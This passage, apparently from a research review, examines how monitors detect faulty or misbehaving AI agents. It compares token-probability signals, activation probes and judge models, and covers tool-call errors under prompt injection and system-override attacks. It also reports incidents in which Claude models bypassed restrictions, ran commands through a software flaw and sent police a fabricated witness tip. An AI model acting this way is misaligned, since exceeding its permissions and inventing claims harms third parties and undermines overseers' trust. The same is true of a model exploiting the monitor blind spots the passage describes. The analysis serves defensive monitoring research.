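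When Dubey provoked agents into making up figures, the rules caught all 26 cases. But the rules work only for tasks with a known procedure and an answer that software can recalculate, and they can't detect when a tool itself returns a wrong but plausible number.

### Robot failures and detectors trained on them

Surprisal and entropy did even worse in a direct comparison on simulated robot tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tested them on OpenVLA, a robot-control model that outputs its movements as tokens and succeeded at 51 per cent of the tasks. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly passed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Negative log-likelihood is the paper's name for surprisal.

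| Signal | Tasks used to develop the detector | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy in the run | 0.514 | 0.521 |
| Mean entropy | 0.513 | 0.491 |
| Highest surprisal | 0.494 | 0.525 |
| Mean surprisal | 0.506 | 0.495 |
| Hide-and-Seek's trained detector | 0.852 | 0.834 |

The figures for surprisal and entropy varied by about 0.02 to 0.07 between repeats of the experiment, so the small differences between the two signals are not meaningful. The results are probably poor because the model can be confident and wrong. If it has misjudged where a cup is, it may confidently close the gripper in the wrong place.

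The trained detector reads the model's activations and learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures. It searches for the moment in a failed run that differs most from anything in successful runs. Learning from failed runs gives it a large advantage over token probabilities, which need no such examples. A method that measured how close the activations were to known examples scored 0.758 on familiar tasks and 0.639 on new ones, so unfamiliarity was also an unreliable signal.

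A detector that reads activations can be much faster than a judge. A judge model that assessed each moment from the robot's camera images took 2.3 seconds per step and had a balanced accuracy of 0.712. The trained detector took a thousandth of a second and averaged 0.843 on the same tasks.

*TrajAD* instead trains a judge on examples of failure. It starts with 34,436 good runs from tasks such as mathematics, programming and web browsing, alters a step in each, and has a language model write a continuation consistent with the mistake. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, which were paired with the originals to make a collection of 63,484. About a third of the faulty runs fail at the task, a third waste steps, and a third continue when the task is already finished or has become impossible. Human reviewers checked 500 of the labels and agreed with 96.2 per cent of the fault types and 94.5 per cent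 of the fault locations.

A four-billion-parameter model trained on this collection was better at finding faults, and the steps where they began, than general-purpose models given only instructions. A judge may need to see the whole run to spot wasted steps, because each step can look ordinary on its own. For example, an agent might open a page, go back and open it again.

This collection may overstate how well the trained model detects faults, though. A language model wrote the later part of every faulty run, so a detector could learn to recognise that language model's style as well as the faults. Half the runs are also faulty, a far higher share than in deployment, so a good score here is weak evidence of how many of a deployed monitor's alarms would be genuine.

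### Wrong tool calls under attack

In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) compared surprisal and entropy. They ran three small open models, under normal conditions and under three kinds of attack, on the AgentDojo tasks, which Zhu and colleagues had used to test MELON. They counted a tool call as wrong if it did not match the correct call for that step.

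The tests compared four signals. The first two, entropy and surprisal, were averaged over the tokens of the tool call. The third, disagreement, was how many of four generated versions of the call differed from the most common version. The fourth was a probe, trained only under normal conditions, that read the model's activations just before the call.

The table gives the AUROC for recognising wrong calls, averaged over the three models.

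| Condition | Probe | Entropy | Surprisal | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Prompt injection | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| System override | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The probe did worst on the largest model under system override, where its AUROC of 0.431 was below chance. Entropy reached 0.758 in the same runs. After the researchers corrected for 72 comparisons, the differences between the probe and the other signals remained significant only for that model and attack. A probe trained on ordinary work may therefore fail under an attack absent from its training data, which matters for designers who hope to use activations instead of a judge to save compute.

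Entropy and surprisal performed almost identically, with AUROCs that differed by at most 0.014 for any model or condition. This is probably because the agents always picked the most probable token. If two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, such an agent picks the first, which has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the surprisal rises to 0.74 bits and the entropy to 0.97. Because the two measures rise together, the experiment can't show which is better, just as some experiments on people can't separate two definitions of surprise. Expectation contrast would be useless with these settings because it is always zero when no alternative is more probable than the chosen token.

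An AUROC of about 0.75 is much more encouraging than the robot results, although AUROC and balanced accuracy are not directly comparable. It doesn't contradict the claim that an agent's own probabilities are a weak test of its aims, because Bhandari and Lingthep measured whether calls were correct. Their scores don't separate calls that obeyed an attacker from ordinary mistakes, and a small model can be unsure about an argument in a tool call whether or not anyone is attacking it. They also warn against applying the results to agent safety.

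The token measures also couldn't score 311 steps in which the agent should have called a tool but didn't. Dubey similarly found that the monitor couldn't detect seven runs that stopped without finishing. A five-line check for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven.

### From accidents to misconduct

Xu and colleagues, Dubey, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* and *TrajAD* mainly tested accidental failures, though the researchers induced many of them. Bhandari and Lingthep tested both accidents and outside manipulation. None of these studies tested an agent that deliberately pursued its own aim, so their results can't show which signal would detect one. An agent that misbehaves competently may not show the repetition, errors or hesitation that often reveal accidents.

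One of Dubey's tests comes closer, using 604 runs from another collection, ATBench, each labelled safe or unsafe. The monitor's AUROC was 0.779, and it caught 31 per cent of the unsafe runs. It did best when the agent used more access than it should have, catching 51 per cent of those runs, so an agent's behaviour can sometimes reveal that it has exceeded its authority. The monitor did worst when the agent gave inaccurate information, catching 4 per cent of those runs.

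### The false police tip

Real incidents are a useful check on these tests because nobody designed them to suit a detector. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a restriction or a fee, and bypassed limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects.

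The best-documented case began on 18 July 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it filled in the form for tips from the public.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Its instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. The police site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

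Nothing stopped the tip at the time. Bot Mutiny cites a report that Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, but does not say how the company found it. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic had found earlier and more serious incidents by searching stored transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident when they examined those in August.

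Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This resembles the combination of a low-compute filter and a judge discussed earlier, but the filter selected transcripts by what the model might have been able to reach, not by how surprising its actions were. The search also took place after the event, so it could not prevent harm.

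### What each kind of surprise would have needed to know

The published accounts don't include surprise scores for the police tip, so the following is inference, and the probabilities are invented.

Surprisal would have depended on how the monitor grouped actions. If it counted all form submissions as one action, and the agent submitted a form on one page in five, the tip to the police would have had only 2.3 bits of surprisal. If it counted reports to the police separately, and the agent sent one on one page in 100,000, the tip would have had 16.6 bits. But someone would first have had to decide to separate police forms from newsletter forms, which is partly a judgement about harm.

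Expectation contrast could have detected this submission only with an expectation that the agent would stop first, which the instructions didn't supply for this form. Fortune reports a separate incident in which Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping first. A monitor given the information that Claude was meant to stop could have compared the submission with that definite expectation.

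To use Bayesian surprise, a monitor would have needed a suitable hypothesis. Anthropic believes that the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the tip might have barely changed the probability that an attacker had hijacked the agent or that its aims had changed. A more useful hypothesis is that the agent was treating a real website as an exercise. Suppose this hypothesis had a prior probability of 0.1. Suppose also that an agent making this mistake would send a false tip with probability 0.2, and one that understood the situation would do so with probability 0.001. The tip would then raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.96, a Bayesian surprise of 2.9 bits.

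Entropy would have helped only if the agent had been undecided about submitting the form. Even then, this page would have been hard to pick out, because an agent that has to invent a task on every page always has many acceptable options.

A judge of harm would have needed to know that the form led to real police and that the agent had witnessed nothing. The web address and the text of the tip would probably have shown both. A judge that could also read the page would have seen that it gave no description that anyone could match. This is similar to Dubey's check on invented figures, which tests whether a statement can be traced to something the agent received.

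Anthropic attributes most of the actions it reported to "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The cases in which Claude reached restricted data are closer to misconduct than the tip is, because Claude went past a restriction without an attacker telling it to, but they aren't evidence of a hidden aim.

Methods that detect outside influence, such as MELON and CausalArmor, would probably have passed these actions, because the user's own task led to them. A baseline learned from the model's past behaviour might also have passed them, if the model often persisted in this way. To flag them as surprising, a monitor would have needed a baseline in which a well-behaved agent stops and reports the obstacle. It would also have had to classify the obstacle as a restriction rather than, say, a broken link, which an agent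 may reasonably try to get past.

Anthropic's response relies on recognising particular behaviours. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That description doesn't obviously cover the police tip, since the agent's task was to use live web pages. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since built tools that, when the company tested them, blocked all the cases in its October report. Anthropic has also cut off internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The test on past cases is good evidence that the tools would catch repeats, but weaker evidence that they would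 catch actions nobody has yet thought to look for.
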